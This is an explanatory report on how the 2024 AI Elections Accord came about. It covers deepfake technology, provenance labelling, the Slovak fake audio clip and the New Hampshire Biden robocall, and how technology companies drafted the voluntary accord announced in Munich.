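# How the 2024 AI Elections Accord Came About: Origins, Drafting and Launch at the Munich Security Conference

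## Why technology companies feared AI fakes in the 2024 elections

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, also called the AI Elections Accord, is a voluntary agreement that twenty technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024) describes the conference as an annual gathering of heads of state, diplomats, and military and intelligence officials. The companies promised to act against AI-generated audio, video and images meant to deceive voters. Many elections were due that year, and tools for faking a voice or a face had become cheap and convincing within about a year.

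### The election calendar

People called 2024 the year of elections because the voting cycles of several very populous countries coincided. India, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh all held national votes. Together they had about 2.4 billion people, according to population figures in *The 2024 Global Elections Super-Cycle* (2024) by International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that studies elections.

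Counts of the countries voting in 2024 varied. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) cited more than 40 countries and more than four billion people. Lawless, in *Over 50 countries go to the polls in 2024* for the Associated Press, counted more than 50 countries with half the world's population. Ewe (2023), in *The Ultimate Election Year*, counted at least 64, plus the European Union. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Meeting the moment* (2024) that over 65 nations would vote from March onwards.

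The counts probably differ largely because each source defined an election differently. Mohan reports that the United Nations Development Programme reached 72 nations by including votes for local representatives. Smith did not list the countries he counted. His total is higher than the Associated Press's even though it leaves out Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Indonesia, which had all voted by mid-February. He may have counted each of the EU's 27 member states for the European Parliament election in June, which would explain most of the difference.

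The four billion figure is too high as a count of voters. Zócalo Public Square's *2024 Will Be the Biggest Election Year in World History* gives 4.2 billion as the population, including children, of the 76 countries with national votes. International IDEA later found that 1.6 billion people cast ballots. Some of those voters had little choice, as Lawless expected no real contest in Russia or Belarus, with or without deepfakes. Even so, a company with one product in dozens of countries faced one election after another with almost no pause.

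### How the fakes work and what they cost

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The software is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) described a leading method of the time, the generative adversarial network. One network, the generator, produces a sample that imitates the training data. A second, the discriminator, rates how close the imitation is, and the generator uses that rating to improve its next sample.

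Making a face-swap video took some effort. Chesney and Citron describe a New York Times reporter who used a free-standing app to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He supplied 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of Pratt and got a semi-realistic video, but he needed help from someone with experience to make a realistic one.

By 2023 many image generators used diffusion models instead, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description, so the user only has to type a sentence. Voice cloning also became easier. Older systems cut a speaker's recordings into fragments and rearranged them, which required many recordings of that person. Newer models learn the general patterns of speech from many speakers, then use a recording of one person to read any typed text in that person's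 voice.

Smith gave an example of how cheaply fakes could be made. In 2023 Microsoft's AI for Good Lab used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, with matching voice and lip movements. Smith speaks no more than a few words of either language. The $20 excludes staff labour, so it is an imperfect guide to what an amateur could do. For audio alone, Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, estimated in July 2023 that making a cloned voice clip should take less than a few minutes. The Washington Post reported in February 2024 that fakes had improved so quickly over the previous year that some were hard to tell from real recordings. On 15 February, the day before the announcement in Munich, OpenAI presented a tool that generates realistic video up to a minute long from a text prompt.

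### Provenance and watermarks

The industry's main technical answer was to label AI content when a tool creates it. Provenance data is attached to a file and records who made the file, when, and with what product. The common standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. Bruegel's *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024) mentions the standard's two protections, a hash and a signature. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The signature is a cryptographic seal on the record that lets a later reader check whether anyone has altered it.

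The record's weakness is that anyone can remove it simply by taking a screenshot. AUS AI Hub's *OpenAI takes steps to boost AI-generated content transparency* quotes a statement in which OpenAI accepted that people can remove the data, though they cannot easily fake it. Platforms can also accidentally remove it when their systems process an upload.

A watermark is embedded in the picture or sound itself. In a letter to US senator Mark Warner, OpenAI described it as a subtle signal that a viewer or listener does not notice but the right tool can detect. Because a watermark survives the loss of attached data, Smith recommended using both. Editing can still degrade a watermark, so Smith also suggested storing a fingerprint of each image in a secure database, so that a checker could match a stripped copy to its original record.

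These methods do not help with a fake from a tool that adds no label, so a missing label does not prove that a recording is real. Such tools were common in early 2024. Google had shown its watermarking technology but did not require customers to use it, The Washington Post noted. Labelling was least developed for audio and video, according to Bond. The fakes that had caused the most alarm, before Slovakia's election in September 2023 and New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, were audio. The companies conceded in the accord that no combination of these techniques could "fully mitigate" the risk.

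### Early uses in campaigns

American campaigns were already trying generative AI tools in the spring of 2023. In April the Republican National Committee released an advertisement with AI-generated scenes of disaster following a second Biden victory. In June a video from Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign showed three AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist.

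The case that came up most often afterwards dates from July, when Never Back Down, a political action committee supporting DeSantis, made a television advertisement for Iowa in which a cloned Trump voice attacked the state's governor, Kim Reynolds. Jacobson and Tuquero (2023) explain in *A pro-Ron DeSantis ad used AI to create Donald Trump’s voice* that Trump had written the words on social media but had never spoken them. CBS News' *Super PAC supporting DeSantis targets Trump in Iowa with ad* found the voice stilted and somewhat robotic, and reported that the advertisement gave no explicit notice that it was artificial. The advertisement was part of a seven-figure purchase of airtime.

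The advertisement is fairly weak evidence of deception because the message was Trump's own, and Lyu called it "not hugely misleading" for that reason. It is better evidence about norms, since a well-funded group had put an opponent's cloned voice on television and readily confirmed doing so. When Jacobson and Tuquero asked several presidential campaigns about their AI policies, only two replied. Francis Suarez's campaign was using tools with AI components, while Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s said it would not use AI to put words in anyone's voice.

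Smith's example from Britain was a series of fake videos of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that appeared from December 2023. *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta's Advertising Platform* (2024), the main account of them, by the research firm Fenimore Harper, found 143 paid advertisements on the platform of Meta, Facebook's parent company, between 8 December and 8 January. They cost at most £12,929 in total and may have reached up to 462,000 people (Meta publishes only ranges, and these are the upper limits). In a typical advertisement, a fake BBC newsreader introduced a fake Sunak, who then spent three minutes recommending an investment app.

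The Sunak videos were therefore frauds meant to bring in deposits rather than votes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) places them in a scam campaign that ran from 2022 to early 2024 and also used the opposition leader, Keir Starmer. Smith presented the videos as part of a growing risk to elections without mentioning the scam. The episode does support a narrower worry, that a political operation could have bought the same reach. Someone had paid Meta to show voters a fake prime minister, against Meta's advertising rules, and Fenimore Harper found that very few of the advertisements had come down.

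Other politicians used cloning on themselves or their allies. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, used AI to deliver speeches from jail. In Indonesia, a party leader shared a video, labeled as AI-generated, that recreated the face and voice of the dead dictator Suharto (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). Cases like these made it hard to write a simple ban on political deepfakes.

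### Those who expected less

Many of the officials who run elections were calmer than the companies. In a fact sheet dated 18 January, CISA (2024), the US agency responsible for election security, told election officials that generative AI would probably not introduce new risks in 2024 but might amplify existing ones. Its examples included cloned voices that impersonate election staff to obtain sensitive information, and enough fake voter calls to overwhelm an office's phone lines. CISA regarded these as old tactics that AI made faster, more sophisticated and much cheaper, and it mostly recommended the same security practices it had recommended for years.

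Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state, expressed the same view at a meeting of state election chiefs in February, calling AI an "amplifier" and rejecting talk of a "calamity-inducing monstrosity". Researchers at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought the leading technological threat was the spread of false and hateful content on social media, whether people or AI had made it. By contrast, Joe Kiniry, chief scientist of the election technology company Free & Fair, said of adversaries' use of the new tools that "it's going to be awful".

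CISA and the companies disagreed less than their tone suggests. Global Government Forum's *Tech firms sign pact to counter AI deepfakes as elections near* reports that IBM's Christina Montgomery also said disinformation was nothing new and spoke of "amplified risks". In the accord, the companies acknowledged that cheapfakes, deceptive edits made with ordinary tools, could serve the same purposes as AI fakes. They and CISA disagreed mostly about how much a large drop in cost matters. CISA later judged that its forecast had held up. On election night in November, its adviser Cait Conley told reporters that AI had lowered the barrier for malicious actors without creating fundamentally new problems (Livesay, 2024, *CISA’s Conley*).

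A second worry was that once voters knew convincing fakes existed, politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Chesney and Citron named this the "liar's dividend". The tactic is older than good deepfakes. The American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by hypothetical responses. When participants had read about the scandal in text, a false claim of misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. The claim largely failed when they had seen the scandal on video. This is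 only partly reassuring, because the experiments did not test audio on its own, the form in which both Fouts's remarks and the most worrying fakes had circulated. The liar's dividend also complicates efforts to educate the public. At the February meeting, officials worried that teaching people to doubt what they see online could lead them to distrust everything, including accurate information from election offices.

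### The rules at the start of 2024

Congress had passed no law on AI in political campaigns, and proposals to ban deceptive election deepfakes or create a federal agency for AI had made little progress. States were moving faster. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, legislators in about 32 states had introduced bills on election deepfakes between the start of the year and mid-February. The Federal Communications Commission had just confirmed that existing law prohibits AI-generated voices in robocalls, but its ruling did not cover the same audio on social media or in a campaign advertisement.

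In Europe, the Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. But it governs platforms and search engines, and places no general duty on developers of voice-cloning tools. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which would cover developers, was still awaiting approval, which was expected in April.

The closest thing AI developers had to a common rule was a set of voluntary promises. On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made them to the Biden administration, which announced them in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). One was to develop provenance or watermarking systems so that users could tell when audio or visual content came from AI. But the full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits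 the promises about particular models to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2, so these promises did not cover the tools people were already using to make fakes. ElevenLabs, whose software researchers later linked to the fake Biden call, was not among the seven companies, and neither were TikTok and X. The text contains nothing specific to elections and no promise about how social networks should handle fakes that appear on them.

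The companies meant those commitments to last until regulation replaced them, but by early 2024 regulation was clearly going to arrive after many of the year's votes. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argued that even a perfect mandatory scheme could not have taken effect in time. Smith wrote that by the end of 2023 everyone seemed to agree that something had to be done about deepfakes, but too few people were doing enough, especially together. He was speaking for a company that preferred to be seen acting, and the firms had other motives too. Regulators and activists were pressing them, and Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center pointed out that they had a vested interest in keeping their tools out of election scandals. Writing their own pledge also let them favour labels over removal, while conservative critics in Congress and the courts were attacking platforms for policing political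 speech.

Several technology companies already had their own rules. TikTok banned AI fakes of public figures in political endorsements, Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, and OpenAI did not allow chatbots that impersonated candidates. But a fake made with one company's tool usually spreads on another company's platform, which Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, gave as the reason for the industry to act together. Labelling also depends on cooperation between companies. Even if OpenAI attached a signed record to every image it generated, voters on Facebook or X could not use it unless those platforms preserved and displayed it.

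## The fake recordings in Slovakia and New Hampshire

### The Slovak clip

Slovakia elected a new parliament on 30 September 2023 (some reports on the accord's launch wrongly put the vote in November). The two leading parties were Smer, whose leader Robert Fico promised to end military support for Ukraine, and the liberal, pro-European Progressive Slovakia under Michal Šimečka. Two days before the vote, Slovaks began sharing a clip in which Šimečka and Monika Tódová, a journalist at Denník N known for her reports on corruption around Fico, seemed to discuss buying votes.

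The clip runs for 2 minutes and 13 seconds and shows only two low-resolution photographs, one of each supposed speaker. The International Press Institute, a press-freedom organisation, has published a translated transcript. In it, the fake Šimečka counts on votes from "the settlements", meaning Roma villages, and the fake Tódová asks how she will get her own reward. The sound was poor enough that whoever made the clip added subtitles. Tódová said the voice sounded like hers, but she found the conversation so stupid that she laughed.

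Nobody has established who made the recording or with which tool. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the data analyst Josef Šlerka could not tell whether the maker had dubbed a recording with AI or generated the speech with a trained model. Robert Barca, who checks Slovak Facebook posts for the news agency AFP, knew of no affordable and reliable detector for AI audio, so he consulted outside experts and pointed to passages where the intonation was unnatural. A second fake from the same campaign portrayed Šimečka as planning to raise the tax on beer.

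### From Telegram to Facebook

According to its metadata, the file was created shortly after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, posted the clip on his Telegram channel, where it got about 13,000 views. He had forwarded it from a private account called "Gabika Ha", and the clip has not been traced further back. Kőváry Sólymos found that Harabin had forwarded material from that account 27 times before. When asked about the clip, Harabin said he did not remember sharing anything like it.

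Most of the audience came from Facebook. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted the clip on his two personal accounts at about three in the afternoon, where it drew roughly 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. Barca put the total at more than 100,000 views, with another 30,000 from a single Instagram post. Copies also spread through TikTok, YouTube and chain emails.

The timing led people to suspect Russia. That same morning Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused the United States of manipulating the Slovak election in favour of Progressive Slovakia, and the next evening Harabin told Russian state television that there were signs of rigging. Daniel Milo, who led the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats, saw similarities between Naryshkin's statement and the clip but said he could not prove a connection.

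### Who could answer it

Slovak law imposes a 48-hour silence before a vote, during which the media may not report on the election and politicians may not comment on it publicly. The clip appeared just as the silence began, and many accounts attribute the damage it did to this timing. Some rebuttals still appeared. According to the International Press Institute's timeline, Denník N called the clip a hoax at 15:58, less than an hour after Marček's post, and the police published a warning at 16:41. Šimečka dismissed it as "colossal, blatant stupidity". The silence probably did more to limit the reach of these denials, since it kept the story out of the broadcasts and campaign appearances where many more voters would have heard them.

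Meta's policy on manipulated media was a separate weakness because it covered altered video but not altered audio. The Slovak clip was a video file, but it showed ordinary photographs and only the sound was fake. Meta therefore had to rely on its fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations such as AFP rate posts and Facebook labels the false ones. AFP's checkers started work at 15:45 and published their finding shortly before 22:00 the same day. Barca said that contacts among experts, not Meta, had alerted him to the posts.

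Facebook labelled the clip as false the same day, but Marček's copy was still online when Kőváry Sólymos published her article in November. Slovakia's media regulator contacted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which blocked or deleted copies, while Telegram left the clip up. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, complained that "the damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days". But in this case the police warning came less than five hours after Harabin's post, and AFP's finding came less than ten hours after it.

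Tódová asked for a criminal investigation. The prosecutor refused in January 2024, telling her, by her account, that there was no recognisable offence.

### Whether it swung the election

Smer won with almost 23 percent of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18. Because Šimečka had been ahead in exit polls, commentators asked whether this was the first election a deepfake had decided. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), a commentary in Harvard's Misinformation Review, argues that crediting the deepfake with the result is too simple.

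The exit polls are weak evidence that the clip swayed voters. De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that the polls understated Fico's support because distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, and the director of the polling company Focus admitted a mistake. Pollsters conduct exit polls after people have voted, so if the clip had turned voters against Šimečka, the exit poll should already have reflected that. A gap between the exit poll and the count points to a polling error, whether or not the clip changed votes.

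Forecasts made before the vote fit the result better. On the eve of the election, Russian state television cited sociologists who expected 18 to 25 percent for Smer and 15 to 20 percent for Progressive Slovakia, and both parties finished within those ranges. The channel is a poor source and did not name the sociologists, but it also quoted The Guardian's report that most analysts expected a narrow win for Fico. His lead of about five points was wider than "narrow", so a late shift is possible, and the clip is only one of its possible causes.

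De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on conditions that existed long before September. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, which had collapsed in December 2022. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active since at least 2010, sympathy for Russia had a long history, and many voters were tired of the war and resented aid to refugees. More than half of the population already believed stories about election manipulation. The clip therefore matched what many people already suspected, which might have made it easier to believe but also left fewer people whose minds it could change.

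They do not conclude that the clip was harmless. Private messaging hides much of what people share, so low estimates of reach may be wrong, and politicians gave this clip an authority that an anonymous account could not. The known view counts give a rough scale. Slovakia has about 3.5 million Facebook users, so even if each of the roughly 130,000 recorded views came from a different person, the audience would equal less than 4 percent of them. Some of those viewers surely opposed Šimečka already. But nobody counted how many people received the chain emails.

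De Nadal and Jančárik cite no survey of which voters heard the clip, whether they believed it, or whether it changed their vote or kept them at home. Without such data, the claims that the clip swung the election and that it had no effect are both unproven.

### The Biden robocall

New Hampshire held its presidential primary on Tuesday 23 January 2024, and some of Joe Biden's supporters were campaigning for Democrats to write his name on the ballot. On the Sunday evening before the primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump. Voting in the primary does not affect anyone's right to vote in November.

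The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, reconstructed the operation from subpoenaed emails, text messages and a long interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant who organised it. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script himself and included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed the script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician whom the FCC does not name. The magician made the audio with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on Kramer's behalf. Pindrop, an audio security company, also found that the recording was made with ElevenLabs' software.

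The $150 paid only for the voice. To deliver the message, Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of telephone numbers, and gave it a file of people who had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary. Voice Broadcasting used equipment from its sister company, Life Corporation, and a carrier called Lingo Telecom put some of the calls onto the public network. Kramer had first asked for about 25,000 calls. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, the companies had placed 9,581, to both live listeners and answering machines. Fewer people than that probably heard the whole message.

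Kramer also carefully chose the number that recipients saw on their caller ID. It belonged to the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was treasurer of the political committee behind the write-in campaign. Kramer had found the number in federal campaign-finance filings and told investigators that people are more likely to answer a local call. With his permission, Voice Broadcasting went beyond his original plan and added a line telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. Lingo then wrongly gave the calls the highest rating for trustworthy caller ID, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

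### How New Hampshire found out

The false number also exposed the scheme quickly. The first puzzled voter called the former party chair at about 6:17 that evening, two minutes after the start time Kramer had set. By eight o'clock ten more calls had come in from unfamiliar numbers, and one woman said she had just heard from President Biden. The former chair left dinner to start correcting the message and reported it to the state attorney general's office the next morning. News media covered the calls that Monday, and the White House confirmed that the recording was fake.

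New Hampshire therefore had a public rebuttal about a day before its polls opened, with no silence rule to limit it. But fact-checkers cannot label a phone call as they can an online post, so a voter who heard the message on Sunday and missed Monday's news had no warning that it was fake.

Finding the culprit took longer. An industry group that tracks robocalls led investigators to Lingo, and Lingo and Life identified the next links in the chain, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because of the false number. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. When the technology companies announced their accord on 16 February, the public knew about some of the telephone companies involved but not about Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer took responsibility three days later.

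Kramer said he had acted to force new rules on AI, and compared himself to a security agency's tester who gets through airport checks to expose their flaws. The FCC found that he had meant to deceive voters. His conduct supports that finding, since he stayed silent for weeks and the magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer had also worked for Dean Phillips, Biden's challenger in the primary, though he said Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls.

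The public record contains little about the call's effect on turnout. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) notes that three voters who later sued had all recognised the call as fake, and that all three voted. People who sue over such a call are hardly typical of those who received it. The FCC did not need to show that anyone had stayed at home, because the law on false caller ID requires only an intent to defraud or cause harm. Neither the lawsuit nor the FCC's case produced an estimate of lost votes.

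### The FCC's ruling and the fines

On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the FCC confirmed in a ruling that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices generated by current AI tools. Callers could still use such voices, but, with some exemptions, they needed the recipient's consent beforehand. Kramer's message was a recording, so the act probably applied to it even without the ruling.

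The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids false caller information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm. The content of the call is not decisive under that law, so Kramer could have faced the same penalty if he had used a human impressionist and the same false number. The FCC did not accuse him or Lingo of breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out. It verified a sample of 3,000 calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was so serious. Kramer never contested the fine. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

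### The trial and the civil case

New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. The Georgetown Free Speech Project put the initial number of charges at 26. Kramer had admitted to creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), but a jury acquitted him of all the charges on 13 June 2025.

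The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan voting-rights group, and the three voters had filed a civil suit against Kramer in March 2024. He never appeared in court, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended judgment against him under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws. The magistrate explained that the acquittal did not prevent this, because civil claims need only a preponderance of the evidence. The magistrate also recommended awarding each voter $7,500, three times the basic damages, because Kramer had acted knowingly.

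The district court then entered the judgment and permanently barred Kramer from making similar calls anywhere in the country, according to the League of Women Voters, which called it a critical precedent. It is a weaker precedent than the League suggests, because Kramer conceded the alleged facts by failing to appear, so they were never tested in court. The magistrate also only assumed that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Voice Broadcasting and Life had settled earlier, acknowledging that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

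On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to waive the consent rule so that it could make political calls to mobile phones with artificial voices, including AI voices. In September the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* that the group's president, David McIntosh, wanted political speech treated the same as calls about deliveries and doctor's appointments. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, urged her colleagues to refuse.

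Copying Kramer's scheme would remain risky even if the FCC agreed, because some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology nevertheless warned, in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), that campaigns would use the change to deceive voters. By 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections, an FCC spokesperson had said the agency had no plans to move towards an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

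### Two routes to the voter

For a pledge among technology companies, how each fake spread matters more than which voice tool made it. The Slovak clip spread mainly on social platforms, whose owners could label or delete it once someone had shown it was false. The Biden recording went from a voice-broadcasting firm through a telephone carrier to people's phones, without needing a social platform. ElevenLabs was the only AI company involved, and its chance to stop the fake came on the Saturday morning when the magician made the audio.

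## How the companies drafted the accord and what they agreed

Work on the accord probably began before the New Hampshire robocall of 21 January 2024, though the robocall may have added urgency. In Microsoft's post for the launch, Smith wrote that deepfakes had become a growing topic in the world's capitals as 2023 ended, and that the need for "a new sense of urgency" had sparked the companies' joint work. He did not say when the companies first met or wrote a first draft.

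The Slovak clip came early enough to have been a cause of the accord, but Smith did not mention it in the post. His examples of fakes aimed at voters were the New Hampshire calls and the Sunak videos. GZERO Media reported that he used New Hampshire again at a panel in Munich the day after the launch. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, Smith (2024) listed Slovakia's 2023 election among those where Microsoft had seen foreign cyber and influence operations. His choice of examples in February may reflect which fakes his readers had heard of.

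### Microsoft before the accord

On 7 November 2023 Microsoft set out its own plans for the coming elections. *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections* (Smith and Hutson, 2023) promised campaigns a tool for attaching signed C2PA records to their pictures and videos, and a team to advise them on AI and security. Election authorities would get direct access to Microsoft's security staff, and the Bing search engine would point voters to reliable sources. Microsoft also endorsed a Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political advertisements, with exceptions for parody, satire and news.

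None of these measures was an agreement with other AI companies, though Smith and Hutson called for governments, companies and civil society to build on each other's work. The next day, Microsoft's director of information integrity, Masterson (2023), told a Senate forum in a written statement that Americans would be voting amid war, worries about foreign interference and the rise of generative AI.

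In November, Smith and Hutson had written that candidates should have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness and deceive the public. Microsoft included this idea in its plans for carrying out the accord, and on the day of the launch it opened a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves.

Microsoft also had a stake in how an agreement divided the work. It sold synthetic voice technology and image generators and hosted AI models in its data centres, but it also owned LinkedIn and a gaming network, where users could spread fakes. Smith presented this range of businesses as an advantage, because the company could see the whole problem. It also gave Microsoft a reason to want a shared scheme, since the company stood to bear some of the burden whether it fell on toolmakers or on platforms. Google and Meta, which both made image generators and ran large social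 platforms, were in much the same position.

In April 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*, Microsoft, Facebook, LinkedIn and Arm were among 34 companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. All four later signed the elections accord, Facebook as Meta. The similar title and shared signatories suggest that the 2018 accord was a model, though Smith's launch post does not mention it. He wrote that the new accord built on the White House commitments of July 2023 and the EU's Digital Services Act. He also praised the Paris Call on cybersecurity and the Christchurch Call on violent extremism online as examples of the broader cooperation he wanted next. Both included governments and civil society, whereas only companies signed the elections accord.

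### The leaked draft

News of the accord had leaked by Tuesday 13 February, three days before the launch. Axios (2024) credited Politico's European edition with the first report. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by NDTV, credited The Washington Post. Axios and the Post had each obtained a copy of the text. AFP reported that the companies were still negotiating it.

Much of the draft that Axios saw was already final. It had seven principles: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. The published AI Elections Accord has the same seven in the same order. The passages that Axios and the Post quoted also match the published text, apart from some capitalization. One of these passages lists "dissemination" twice in the same sentence, an error that remained in the published accord.

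The commitments are harder to compare because Axios summarised them in five points, while the final text has eight. One of the five was an offer of resources to researchers working on the same risks. The closest promises in the final text are to engage with academics and to support other people's efforts, for instance by releasing open-source tools. The companies may have softened the offer in the last three days, or Axios may have paraphrased it loosely.

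The list of companies changed far more than the text. Both outlets named six companies, Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Associated Press' *Tech companies plan to sign accord to combat AI-generated election trickery* (2024) also gave the expected number as "at least six". By Friday there were twenty. X signed, although The Washington Post had reported that it was not a signatory to the draft. ElevenLabs also signed, and it had an obvious reason to because researchers had linked its software to the fake Biden call. It is unclear when either company joined the talks.

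### Who wrote it

The most direct evidence of authorship is the Post's report that Google, Microsoft and Meta developed the agreement with OpenAI, Adobe and TikTok. The Post did not give its source, but it may have relied on a statement in which the companies said the same six "and others" were working jointly on the accord. O'Brien and Swenson wrote that the major platforms "helped broker" the deal. Both reports are consistent with a small group agreeing on a text and then recruiting other companies, but neither identifies who proposed the accord or wrote the first draft, and the companies' own accounts do not settle either question.

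Microsoft could plausibly have initiated the accord. Its spokesman, David Cuddy, gave the joint statement to the Post, and Smith published a long account of the accord's purpose on the day of the launch. But Adobe gave Axios the same statement and Meta gave it to AFP, so the six had probably agreed on common wording for the press. Afterwards, Microsoft did not claim to have played the leading role. Smith told the Senate in September 2024 that the company had joined others in signing the accord, and Microsoft (2024) described itself as a signatory in a letter to Senator Mark Warner.

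The Munich Security Conference calls itself the accord's "Convener". Its launch announcement quoted its chairman, Christoph Heusgen, as proud "to offer a platform" for the companies (Munich Security Conference, 2024). The work it lists as convener all took place after the launch, when it coordinated the signatories and held events for them in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and in Munich in February 2025. The conference therefore seems to have been more a host than an author. Its staff may have helped bring the companies together before the launch, but there is no public evidence that they wrote any of the text.

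### What the accord covered

The companies set out to counter what they called Deceptive AI Election Content. They defined it as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" in an election, or that give voters false information about when, where or how they can lawfully vote.

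The definition leaves out text, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives the wrong polling date. The Brennan Center (2024) criticised this omission. The definition also excludes cheapfakes, and it would exclude a realistic AI picture of a riot that never happened, unless the picture also faked a candidate or another key stakeholder in the election. The companies did not explain who counted as a key stakeholder.

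The word "deceptively" allows candidates to use AI openly. At the panel in Munich, Smith gave the example of a candidate, even one in prison, who makes a video of himself with AI and clearly labels it as AI-generated. GZERO Media's *How to protect elections in the age of AI* (2024) took this as a reference to Imran Khan.

The accord covered only the companies' large, publicly accessible platforms and open foundational models, and their large social or publishing platforms. It excluded models and demonstrations intended for research or primarily for business customers. The business exclusion could be important because political consultancies are business customers too. Some companies went further than the accord required. Microsoft told Warner that it added provenance records to images from both its business service and its consumer tools.

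### Seven goals and eight commitments

The accord sets out goals the companies hoped to achieve and commitments describing what each would do. The table lists the commitments in the order they appear in the accord, with the wording or limits that left companies the most freedom.

| | What the companies promised | What left them room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop technology to identify realistic AI content or certify where content came from, and label what their own models produce | "working toward" labels, "as appropriate" |
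| 2 | Assess the risk that people will use their models for deceptive election content | Only models in scope |
| 3 | Detect such content on their platforms | "Seeking to"; only content meant for the public |
| 4 | Respond to the content they detect | "Seeking to appropriately address" |
| 5 | Share good practice with each other, and perhaps tools and technical signals | "exploring pathways" |
| 6 | Tell the public how they deal with such content | Examples, but no required figures |
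| 7 | Continue to consult civil society groups and academics | "through established channels or events" |
| 8 | Help the public to recognise and resist such content | "Supporting efforts" |

Smith sorted the eight commitments into three groups. The first two make fakes harder to create with legitimate tools, the next three help companies find fakes and respond to them, and the last three concern transparency and public awareness. He wrote that the first group called on toolmakers to block abusive prompts and quickly ban users who abused their systems. The accord's text is less demanding, because it commits the companies to assessing their models so that they can improve their controls but doesn't require any specific control.

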